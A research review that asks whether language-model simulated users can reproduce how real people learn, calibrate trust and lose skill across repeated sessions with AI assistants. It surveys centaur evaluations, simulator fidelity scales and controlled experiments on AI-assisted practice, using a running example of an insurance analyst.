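# Can simulated users reproduce learning, trust and loss of skill over repeated sessions with AI?

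## What a simulated user is and what changes in a real one

A simulated user is a program, today usually a language model, that plays the human side of an interaction with an AI system. Developers test AI assistants on simulated users, and some also train assistants with them, because real participants cost money and take time. A person changes as they keep using an assistant, but a simulated user normally stays the same throughout a test.

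Suppose an analyst at an insurance firm writes a claims forecast with the same assistant every Monday for two months. In the first week she words her requests badly and checks every figure. By the fourth she knows what the assistant does well and no longer checks the parts it has never got wrong. By the eighth she hands over the whole calculation and might struggle to do it by hand. The assistant's developer wants to know whether those two months helped her. It has no analyst to study, so it gives a language model a short description (an insurance analyst, fairly experienced, short of time) and has it talk to the assistant. Running this test eight times simulates the first Monday eight times, unless somebody has built in a way for one session to change the next.

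### Why developers replace the human

Most AI benchmarks don't involve a user. A model gets an input, produces an output and receives a score. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argued that researchers should make more use of centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and are scored as a pair. They argued that benchmarks influence what researchers work on, so scoring the pair encourages them to build models that make people better at their work. They also argued that it is hard to judge how helpful or interpretable a model is without a person using it. The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists three required parts: a human, with a rule on how much training that person may have; an interface that fixes what each side can see and do; and a scoring rule, including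 budgets for time and compute.

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *CentaurEval*, using programming problems that they had designed to defeat people and models working separately. Each of 45 regular users of coding agents attempted two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. People passed 18.89% of the time alone and 31.11% with Copilot. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, passed 0.67% of the time without human help, though newer models may well do better. The participants worked in two sessions 24 hours apart to limit fatigue, and the researchers balanced the order of tasks so that practice and tiredness would affect both conditions equally. This is a sound way to compare conditions, but the design averages out any change in the participants themselves as noise.

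Those 45 participants worked for at most 180 hours in total, because each task had a one-hour limit. Following them through eight weekly two-hour sessions would take 720 hours, and the developer might replace the assistant before the results were ready. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) concede that ethics approval, recruitment and coordination make human studies far slower and more expensive than running a model over a fixed dataset. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write that researchers must therefore choose between expensive studies that do not scale and automated benchmarks that leave people out, and that machine-learning researchers have largely chosen the benchmarks.

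*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents simulated teams as a "controlled layer between single-agent benchmarks and live human studies", while granting that they only approximate real people. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the human with a model, having an assistant model write advice for a weaker "worker" model, which then does the job. The test is still informative, because the model that did best working alone lost as an adviser on five of seven tasks. But the worker is kept the same for every assistant, so it doesn't gain or lose skill over time.

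Simulated users behave differently from real ones even within one conversation. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer whose goal and constraints are set out in written instructions. The agent looks things up and changes bookings or orders, and a program checks whether the database ends in the right state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer on the same 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform. They tended to give all their information at the start and to adapt to the agent's mistakes without objecting, whereas people pushed back.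 This made the agent's job easier and inflated its success rate.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that developers who train assistants with simulated users also consistently rely on role-playing language models, although instruction-tuned models make predictable and cooperative users. All of these findings concern single sessions, which are easier to simulate than repeated ones. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists simulated humans among the possible participants in a centaur evaluation, but states that no widely trusted "human simulators" exist yet. Its own centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

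### The centaur production function

The Stanford project sums up a centaur evaluation in a formula borrowed from economics:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

In the formula Y = fᵢ(K, L), Y is the performance of the human-AI team and i is the model under test. K is the compute or token budget, which corresponds to capital, and L is the number of minutes of human time, which corresponds to labour. The human-only baseline is fᵢ(0, L) and the AI-only baseline is fᵢ(K, 0). Uplift is the team's score minus either baseline. The derivative ∂fᵢ/∂L is the gain in performance from one more minute of human time.

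L counts every minute equally, whether it falls in week one or week eight. The formula has no term for the skill or trust a person brings to each session. This omission hardly matters for a single session, but it can reverse a result over repeated ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analyst's forecasts in week one score 60 out of 100 when she works alone and 70 with the assistant. In week eight they score 50 and 80. Her uplift, fᵢ(K, L) − fᵢ(0, L), has tripled from 10 to 30, and half of that increase comes from her getting worse at forecasting on her own. A developer who measured the human-only baseline only in week one would report an uplift of 20 in week eight and miss the decline in her unaided performance.

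Research covering multiple sessions often tracks changes in the AI agent rather than the user. Wang and colleagues propose measuring a coding agent's adaptability by subtracting its performance before it has any experience from its performance after a number of sessions. In this formula, the user supplies experience but doesn't change. Wang and colleagues call the evaluation of human-agent collaboration over several sessions "uncharted".

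### Learning, trust and deskilling

*Learning* here means a lasting gain in what a person can do. The analyst may learn the task, so that she forecasts better with or without help, or she may learn the tool, including how to phrase a request, which answers to check and when to start afresh. Wang and colleagues observe that users of coding agents today mostly adapt to the agent in this second way. Learning the tool raises assisted performance but may not change unaided performance, so we can't tell from a rising team score which she has learned. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing people without AI, on a separate set of problems, before and after the assisted session, and any improvement between those tests is learning of the task.

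*Trust* is a person's belief that the AI will perform well. *Reliance* is the act of accepting the AI's output or handing work to it. The two often occur together, but someone with a deadline in ten minutes may accept a draft she does not trust, and someone who thinks highly of the assistant may still do the sums herself because she likes doing them. Wang and colleagues cite a Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools and nearly half of those users did not trust the output. A simulator that stores a single number for both trust and reliance could not represent these people.

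People form trust in an AI by seeing how its work turns out, and more trust is not always better. *Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the AI is on the task at hand. If an assistant gets nearly all sums right but a third of its legal references wrong, a well-calibrated analyst trusts it with the sums and looks up the references. Her trust can become miscalibrated even if it stays the same, because a new version of the assistant may be better or worse than the one she got to know. Kulveit and colleagues would measure calibration by how often people accept or override the AI's suggestions, and how often they are right to. Researchers using this measure observe reliance and infer trust from it, but they don't have to depend on what people say about themselves.

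*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill the person already had, through lack of practice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, an article on AI advice to doctors, separates it from "never-skilling", in which the AI takes over the mental work that would have built the skill, and "mis-skilling", in which people absorb the AI's errors as knowledge. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, a theoretical paper by Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), makes the same distinction between decay and hindered development, and raises the possibility that people do not notice either one. A low score on an unaided test at the end of two months could reflect any of these problems. It indicates deskilling only if the analyst did better before she started using the assistant. A trainee who never could do the calculation should be compared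 with a trainee who learned without the assistant.

A poor unaided score may also mean that the person did not try very hard. Someone used to having help may give up early without it, then return to their old standard the next morning or as soon as the result matters. To distinguish deskilling from this temporary drop in effort, a researcher would need to show that the deficit persists on a later test where the person has a reason to do well. The distinction also matters for a simulator, because a lost skill has to be relearned through practice, whereas effort can recover overnight.

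### What a simulator needs in order to change

To show any of this, a simulator needs a *user state*, meaning a set of variables that describe the user at one moment, such as skill at the task, skill with the tool, trust and habit of delegating. It also needs a *transition rule* that changes those variables from one interaction or session to the next. Adding both to the Stanford formula gives something like this:

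Yₜ = fᵢ(K, L, sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, xₜ, dₜ)

Here sₜ is the user state in session t, xₜ is what happened in that session (what the user did herself, what she handed over, which errors she caught), and dₜ is the time until the next session, which matters because people forget in between. The rule g determines how these produce the user's state in the next session. Pasting the transcripts of earlier sessions into a language model's prompt gives it a record of xₜ but doesn't specify g, so the change in state depends on how the model happens to use the record. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, warn that simulated students built by prompting alone often jump from novice to expert or vary in ability from turn to turn. They recommend pairing the language model with an explicit state and a defined rule, partly because a developer can then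 tell which of the two has failed.

An explicit rule can still be wrong. One developer might write a g in which the analyst learns to forecast by reading the assistant's worked answers, and another might write a g in which she loses a little skill with every forecast she hands over. Both simulators would produce believable conversations, but they would lead to opposite conclusions about the same assistant. Choosing between them requires records of real people over time, so the third requirement is that the state and the rule be *fitted to human data*.

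### The E0 to E4 scale

Yuan and colleagues propose a five-level scale for how much of this a developer has specified. They designed it for simulated students, whose user state is mainly knowledge, but this report applies it to simulated users of any kind.

| Level | What the developer specifies | The insurance analyst at that level |
|---|---|---|
| E0, unspecified | Nothing about what the user knows, why she errs or how she changes | "Act as an insurance analyst" |
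| E1, static bounded | A fixed set of things the user knows and does not know | She cannot adjust for seasonal claims, in week one or in week eight |
| E2, curriculum-indexed | A state that an outside signal updates, such as position in a course or a mastery score | Her skill score rises by a set amount after every forecast |
| E3, misconception-structured | Explicit misconceptions or flawed strategies that cause the errors | She confuses claims filed with claims paid, and errs wherever the difference matters |
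| E4, calibrated or learned | A state and a transition rule fitted to human data | Her skill and trust change at rates estimated from records of real analysts |

A reporting card sets checks for each level. For E1, the developer must list what the simulated student does not know and say where the system enforces that limit. For E2, the developer must name a state variable, give the rule for updating it, and include an example in which different values lead to different behaviour. For E3, the same misconception must produce similar errors on problems with the same structure. For E4, the developer must name the dataset and the fitted parameters, report how well the model predicts people's future responses, and compare simulated learning curves with human ones.

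Yuan and colleagues grade five existing systems, and none reaches E4. GPTeach, in which trainee teaching assistants practise on students played by a language model, is at E1 because nothing carries over between sessions. Agent4Edu, which generates synthetic answers to exercises, is at E2 because it tracks proficiency and lets memories fade along a forgetting curve. Generative Students, which answers multiple-choice questions as a student who confuses two concepts, is at E3.

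That last grade shows a problem with the ladder. Under the card's rules, a system may claim a level only if it also meets the criteria of every level from E1 up, and E2 requires a state that changes. Yuan and colleagues describe no rule by which the profiles in Generative Students change. A simulator with well-organised errors can therefore get a high grade even if its user never learns or forgets anything. For repeated sessions, the update rule of E2 and the human data of E4 matter most, so each is worth checking separately, whatever the overall grade. The ladder also needs some adapting for trust, where the nearest thing to a misconception is a false belief about what the assistant can do. The paper proposing the scale states that it has not been tested in use, and that the boundaries of what a language model "knows" in practice are blurrier than the levels suggest.

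Language models at any level short of E4 may lack some of what changes a real user. Kulveit and colleagues think that present-day "human surrogates", their term for simulated users, probably underrepresent cognitive biases, fatigue, emotional states and the diversity of real people. They would use surrogates for quick screening and keep real participants for systems close to release. This is a judgement from a position paper, not a measurement, though it fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that frustration was missing from simulated users within single conversations. Differences like these could bias a two-month test in either direction. Tiredness is one likely reason why the analyst stops checking figures, so a simulated analyst who never tires would check too much and make over-reliance look rarer than it is. A simulated analyst who is too agreeable would accept too much and make over-reliance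 look more common. We can't tell which error is larger without records of real analysts.

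## Experiments that take the AI away after practice

The simplest records of how people change come from experiments that often take less than an hour. Researchers randomly assign people to practise a task with or without an AI, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. If the groups' average scores differ by more than chance would produce, the way people practised caused the difference.

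The insurance firm could do this with a class of trainee analysts. Half of them prepare forecasts with the assistant in the morning, half prepare them alone, and after lunch they all forecast alone. The firm has to assign the trainees at random, because those who would choose the assistant may be weaker, busier or less interested to begin with. In the notation introduced above, the result is

Δ = f(0, L, s_AI) − f(0, L, s_alone)

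Here s_AI is the average trainee's state after practising with the assistant, and s_alone is the average state after practising alone. K is zero on both sides because nobody has the AI during the test. A negative Δ means practising with the AI left people less able than practising alone.

Every simulated user implies some value of Δ. A language model with a fixed persona implies zero, since it forecasts equally well after either kind of morning. A model with the morning's transcripts in its prompt may imply a positive value, because it can copy methods from the assistant's worked answers. Developers can check these values by giving simulated users the same practice and test that people had. If a simulator gets the sign of Δ wrong after 15 minutes of practice, there is little reason to trust its results after two months.

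The immediate drop in performance when a tool is taken away is different from Δ. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls this drop the tool-removal cost and warns that it doesn't measure lost skill. Someone who divides faster with a calculator than by hand will slow down without it, even if their long division is as good as ever.

### Giving up and getting it wrong

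*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 online participants. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, which began with simple sums and ended with three-step calculations. Those in the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had already been given each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

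| Experiment | People analysed | Unaided solve rate, AI group / control | Unaided skip rate, AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.20 / 0.11 |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.10 / 0.07 (not significant) |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.01 |

The first experiment shows the largest gap, but its control group had lost many of its weaker participants. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and people in the AI group could meet that minimum by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with AI.

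The second experiment fixed this. All 667 participants first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those scores to decide whom to exclude. Controls also had a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, which disappeared at the same point as the other group's AI. The two groups now lost similar shares of people (11.7% and 12.9%), and the gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, so much of the original gap was probably an artefact. The remaining gap was fairly robust. Among people who got all three easy problems right, the AI group solved 78% of the final problems and the controls 85%. The 6-point gap is therefore a better target for simulated users than the 17-point one.

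In the third experiment, 201 people answered five reading questions with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. The gap between the two groups was 13 points, so the effect isn't limited to arithmetic.

A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so the solve rate mixes people who tried and failed with people who didn't try. Dividing the solve rate by the share of problems attempted roughly separates the two. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 71% of the problems they attempted and the controls solved 83%, so the gap falls from 17 points to 12. In the second, it falls from 6 points to 4. The separation is imperfect because people skip problems they find hard, but it suggests that practising with AI affected both effort and accuracy. A simulator that stores only a skill level could match the overall gap in solve rates and still get the rate of skipping wrong.

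Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the skipping but tested neither. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect every task to go that fast, so working alone feels slow. Or people who never struggle through a problem may not find out that they can. A simulated user would need different transition rules for each explanation. Impatience would grow with each quick answer, making the next unaided problem feel slower. A person who lacked confidence would presumably gain it after solving a few problems alone.

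### How much the assistant gives away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two assistants that ran on the same model, GPT-4. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part during their maths lessons. The first assistant, GPT Base, was a chat window much like ChatGPT. The second, GPT Tutor, had a prompt that contained the teachers' solutions, notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints and not the answer. A control group practised with textbooks and notes.

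An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the procedure in detail. The pupils had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised under one of the three conditions, and then they sat a closed-book exam. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned whole classrooms to a condition, but the school had placed pupils in classrooms randomly, so this was close to assigning pupils at random.

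Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than with textbooks, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. In the exam, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, or 0.054 below the control average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the controls.

Both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades, so the result is harder to attribute to indifference than the results of Liu and colleagues' experiments, where participants lost nothing by skipping. But each exam came straight after the practice, so it measured what pupils had learned in that lesson rather than what they still knew at the end of term.

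When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", the message that pupils sent most often, it gave the correct answer only 51% of the time. Its errors lowered practice scores by a lot on the problems it tended to get wrong, but they had little effect on the matching exam problems. The researchers detected no effect there from errors of logic and a weak one from errors of arithmetic. Pupils should have done worst on those exam problems if the chatbot had harmed them mainly by teaching them bad methods, so Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main harm came from pupils using it as a crutch. Today's models would make far fewer of these mistakes, which would raise practice scores but would not give pupils any more reason to work a problem out.

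Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and held back the answers. The trial can't strictly separate the effects of these two differences, though the finding about errors suggests that holding back the answers mattered more.

Developers would like to use simulated users for choices like this one, between two versions of an assistant that have the same underlying model but different prompts. Practice scores alone would have led a school to prefer GPT Base to textbooks. Asking the pupils wouldn't have helped, because those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't. A simulator fitted to people's own reports of their learning would repeat both mistakes.

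Getting a complete answer from AI doesn't always harm learning. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, and with less effort. In a second experiment, the tool's users did no better than people who could read an AI-written letter but not edit it, so they seem to have learned from a good example. People can see most of what makes a cover letter good by reading it, but they can't learn how to add fractions from the answer "17/20". A transition rule that lowers skill whenever the user accepts a complete answer would therefore fit the maths pupils but not the letter writers.

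### What people do with the help

People in the same AI group can use the assistant very differently. At the end of Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used the AI. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who did not use the AI solved 89%. The control group solved 77%.

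The participants chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that hints protect people. The non-users practised alone, as the controls did, yet beat them by 12 points. Their scores on the three easy problems had not been detectably different, so those problems must have missed something about ability or motivation. The same unmeasured difference could account for some or all of the hint-seekers' advantage.

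In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write all the code for both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%) and was not significantly faster. The controls learned more even though four of the 26 didn't finish the second task, which everyone in the AI group finished. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The controls had run into more errors while coding and had to fix them without help.

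Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Four people who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Four who kept asking it to find and fix their mistakes averaged 24% and were the slowest, at 31 minutes. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about that code averaged 86%. These patterns are useful suggestions for how a simulated programmer should behave, but the groups, of two to seven people each, are too small to use for setting its learning rates.

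The same project shows how hard it is to keep a control group away from AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people in the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers then switched to a recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings. Such cheating tends to make the two groups more alike, so an online experiment without these checks may understate the effect.

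*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment. Participants played the end of a board game with a chat assistant that had access to the best move, then played similar positions alone. Among 111 Othello players, those who more often asked for the move outright did better with the assistant (a correlation of 0.38) and worse afterwards (−0.22). Those who more often explained their own thinking to the assistant did no better with it but did better afterwards (0.36). One player asked where to go and then typed "now?" four times, narrowly won the assisted game, and averaged 24 of the 64 discs alone. Another asked about general principles, lost the assisted game badly with 19 discs, and then tied for the best unaided score, 36.

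Li and colleagues call these associations. People who explain their thinking may simply look harder at the board, and the study's measures of prior skill were too weak to rule this out. They did test one link experimentally, by rewording real messages and sending them to the assistant again. Rewording a message as a request for the next move made the assistant more likely to give the move, while rewording it as a question about the previous move made the assistant more likely to describe the position.

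A simulated user has to match people's conversational habits as well as how they learn. Suppose a developer has the right rule for how people learn from hints and from answers, but the simulated user asks for answers more often than people do. The assistant will then give more answers, and the simulated user will learn too little.

### Changing the price of help

To find out whether relying on the AI causes weaker learning, researchers need to change how much people rely on it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* by deducting points for help. Their 124 participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in order according to a set of logical rules. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without an AI, then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the correct place of one object. Participants earned one point for each solved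 puzzle and lost 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in another.

People asked for help an average of 6.67 times at the low price and 3.33 times at the high price, a difference that passes only a lenient statistical test. At least 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did. In the final phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the low-price group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the high-price group and 92 for those who had never had the AI. Cheap help seems to have made people slower but no less accurate. A simulator that models skill only as the chance of a right answer would not reproduce this slowdown.

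An earlier study by much the same team, *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (2026), found that heavy users of AI fell behind comparable people in a logic task while light users did not. In the newer study, the number of requests turned out to be a poor guide. Wu, Belem and colleagues looked instead at "solo share", the fraction of the time on each puzzle that a person worked before first asking for help. They fitted this model to the participants' speed and accuracy:

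θ₃ = θ₁ + δ

δ = α₀ + α₁θ₁ + α₂ · Solo + noise

Here θ₁ is a person's ability before the AI phase, θ₃ is their ability after it and δ is the change. The coefficient on solo share, α₂, was 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246. People who worked longer before asking tended to improve more, though the interval only just excludes zero. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests, the coefficient was almost exactly zero.

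This is a transition rule fitted to human data, and the researchers tested its predictions on people left out of the fitting. Its mean squared error for final accuracy was 0.81, a real but modest gain over the 0.89 of a model that predicted the same improvement for everyone. The rule covers only one step, within a session of about an hour, and has no term for the time between sessions. Because people chose when to ask, the results don't establish that making users wait will teach them more. A developer who built the rule into a simulated user and used it to test an assistant that makes users wait would be assuming that effect, not testing it.

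### Slower learning and lost skill

In the logic-puzzle experiment, every group improved. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the high-price group and 1.32 in the low-price group. People in the low-price group may have learned more slowly, but on average they did not lose skill.

Most of these experiments could not have found deskilling, which is a fall from a person's own earlier level of skill. None of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had used Trio, so they had no skill with it to lose. Liu and colleagues did test people before and after, and the answer-seekers' scores fell 11 points while the controls' stayed level. But the first test had one-step problems and the last included harder, multi-step ones, so the two scores aren't on the same scale.

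Warm-up is a more plausible explanation than adults forgetting how to add fractions within 15 minutes. The controls had just worked through 11 problems by hand, one of which appeared again, unchanged, in the final test. Anyone who had copied 11 answers from the AI was starting cold. Annoyance at losing the AI may also have played a part. The controls in the second experiment lost a sidebar, but it only held three familiar examples, while the AI could do all the work.

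Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. A retest the next day, with a few warm-up problems and pay for correct answers, would help show whether a simulator should treat the gap as a temporary state or a difference in skill. Some evidence suggests that such gaps can last. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reports a chess-training trial in which people who could get AI help whenever they wanted were still behind weeks after the training ended. For skills people had already mastered, the evidence comes from workplace studies, including one of doctors who perform colonoscopies, rather than from experiments like these.

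Some experiments found no gap. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), people played a game in which they intercepted moving targets while an AI suggested the best action. The researchers varied when players had this help and found that it neither harmed nor improved their learning. Li and colleagues compared their Othello players with 100 people who had no AI at any point. The assistant raised scores from 21.5 discs to 27.3 while people had it. When they played alone afterwards, the groups differed by only 0.25 discs, with a 95% interval from −0.58 to 1.09. That interval rules out an average loss of one disc, at least for people who, like these, had passed a screening test for writing good prompts.

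So Δ was clearly negative for fractions, school maths and a new programming library, close to zero for two games, and positive for cover letters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also notes that the outcome varies substantially with the design of the interaction. To match these findings, simulated users would have to lose skill after getting help in some cases but not in others.

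Even a simulator that matched all of these results could go badly wrong over eight weeks. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the AI group ended 6 points behind. Suppose a developer considers two transition rules based on that result. The first takes 6 points off a simulated analyst's skill in each weekly session, so she is 48 points behind by week eight. The second treats the gap as the effect of a missed warm-up, which disappears overnight, so she is 6 points behind every week. Both rules reproduce the experiment exactly, so researchers can distinguish between them only by bringing the same people back for later sessions.

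## Experiments that follow the same people over several sessions

A single-session experiment gives one value of Δ, the gap in unaided performance between people who practised with an AI and people who practised alone. If the same people return for more sessions, researchers get a series of values (Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃ and so on) and can see how the gap changes. It may widen by the same amount each session, level off after the second, or close before the next session begins.

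Under one rule, each week's loss is permanent, and the simulated analyst starts week eight 42 points behind the controls. Under the other, each loss comes only from missing a warm-up, and she starts level with them. To tell the two rules apart, researchers have to test people at the start of each session, before they use the assistant, as well as at the end. They also need at least three sessions, because a straight line fits any two points.

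### Dropout and missing control groups

Some people drop out of long studies, and they tend to differ from those who stay. Suppose half the trainee analysts rate the assistant 4 out of 10 and the other half rate it 8. If the first half stop coming, the average rises from 6 to 8 although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this by analysing only people who attended every session, but the curve then describes only those willing to continue. Simulated users never quit unless a developer programs them to, so it is fairest to compare them with people who finished.

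Scores can also change over a month for reasons unrelated to AI, because people get better at a test by repeating it or get bored with it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. By the end, people were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Everyone used the chatbot, so Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The trial measured emotional dependence on the chatbot but not skill. People who talked to it for longer each day ended up more dependent, but they chose how long to talk, so the extra time may not have caused the dependence.

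A control group that never uses AI is also hard to find. Nearly half of Fang and colleagues' participants already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week. In a month-long study, a "no-AI" group does the study's task without AI but may use it for anything else.

### Four weeks of discussing fake news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested people's unaided judgement at the start and end of each session. They recruited 105 people online for sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. Of these, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, which left 67.

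In each session, participants first judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone. Before the experiment, the researchers had removed the items the chatbot got wrong, so it nearly always argued for the right answer.

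| Accuracy compared | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| After discussing an item with the AI, compared with before | +22.4 in week 0, +15.3 in week 2, +26.1 in week 4 |
| Alone at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 (95% interval −15.3 to +1.7) |
| Alone on new items at the end of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 (significant) |

The chatbot helped a lot while people had it. But accuracy at the start of the session, which is the better measure of lasting skill, did not improve. The upper end of the interval is a gain of 1.7 points.

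That result doesn't establish that people kept their skill. If they permanently lost 6 points in each session, as in the first rule for the analyst, they would have been 12 points down at the start of the third. If they recovered fully between sessions, they would have been level. The interval from −15.3 to +1.7 includes both −12 and 0. About four times as many participants would halve the interval's width, which would probably be enough to rule out one of the two.

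Accuracy at the end of the session fell by 7.7 points every two weeks. It fell by 12.9 points every two weeks on fake items and stayed about the same on real ones. People had not simply become more likely to answer "real", since that would have raised their accuracy on real items.

Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness built up within each session and partly wore off before the next, because accuracy at the start of the session fell more slowly, by 3.5 points every two weeks. But both slopes have a standard error of 2.2 points. If they are independent, the 4.2-point difference between them has a standard error of about 3.1 and could easily be chance. Recovery between sessions is plausible, but this study can't confirm it.

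The decline also can't be attributed to the AI, because no group did the same sessions without it. By the third session, people had judged a lot of headlines for modest pay, and they might have become careless even without a chatbot. Rani and colleagues list the missing group as a limitation, and Trattner makes the same criticism. The data give more support to the claim in the paper's title, that these dialogues build no lasting skill, than to the claim in its conclusion, that they undermine independent judgement.

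Trattner proposes two comparison groups for studies like this. One checks similar claims without AI, and the other spends the time on something unrelated. Comparing AI users with the first group would show whether they learned less than they would have by practising alone, and comparing them with the second would show whether they learned anything from the practice. Both groups would still take the tests, which also provide a little practice.

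Participants also agreed with the chatbot more often as the weeks went by, and the rate reached 28.5% in week 4. The starting rate is 20.9% in the paper's results section, next to the statistical tests, but 23.0% in a figure caption and the discussion. The 20.9% figure is the better one to use because the discussion's figures may come from an earlier analysis. Its numbers for how often people questioned the chatbot also differ from those in the results section.

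Most of the rise came by week 2, and the further change by week 4 was not significant. The researchers measured agreement by searching for phrases such as "you're right" and "that makes sense", so some of it may be politeness. It is also reasonable to agree more with a chatbot that is nearly always right. A simulated user who agrees more often over time would therefore match these people without necessarily over-relying on the AI.

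### Other trials of unaided ability

*Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025) included a control group, which Rani and colleagues' study lacked. Participants did eight sessions of puzzles, reading and brainstorming over four weeks. One group could use ChatGPT however they liked, and the other did the same tasks without it. Everyone took parts of a standard intelligence test before and after, and nobody dropped out. The AI made people more efficient but did not change their cognitive scores.

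This is only partly reassuring, because eight sessions of 30 to 60 minutes would probably not change anyone's general intelligence score, even if they affected how well people solve lateral-thinking puzzles unaided. It is like the insurance firm giving its analysts an intelligence test to find out whether they can still forecast. Testing only before and after also can't show how any change developed over time.

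The best-known study is a four-session essay-writing experiment at the MIT Media Lab with 54 participants. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a self-reflection tool, people who wrote with ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling them. Some effects lingered when they later wrote unaided. But *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) criticises the study's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in its reported results and a lack of transparency about its procedure. Weaker connectivity during a task also isn't a measure of lost writing skill. Developers shouldn't tune a simulator to this study until somebody repeats it with more people.

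### Rising and falling trust

Larger trials have measured what people think of an assistant over repeated sessions. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned people to one of three versions: a control that had no information about the user, one that received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one that received a profile based on a questionnaire. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 9.75% dropped out, and the analysis covers 992 who finished.

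In all three groups, ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14 scale points per session, and ratings of closeness rose by 0.15. People also described their conversations as deeper and more intimate (up 0.11 per session). The number of personal details in their messages rose too, fastest with the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Otherwise, personalisation made little difference to these trends. Ratings of how appropriate the replies were didn't change, so people were not just giving higher marks to everything.

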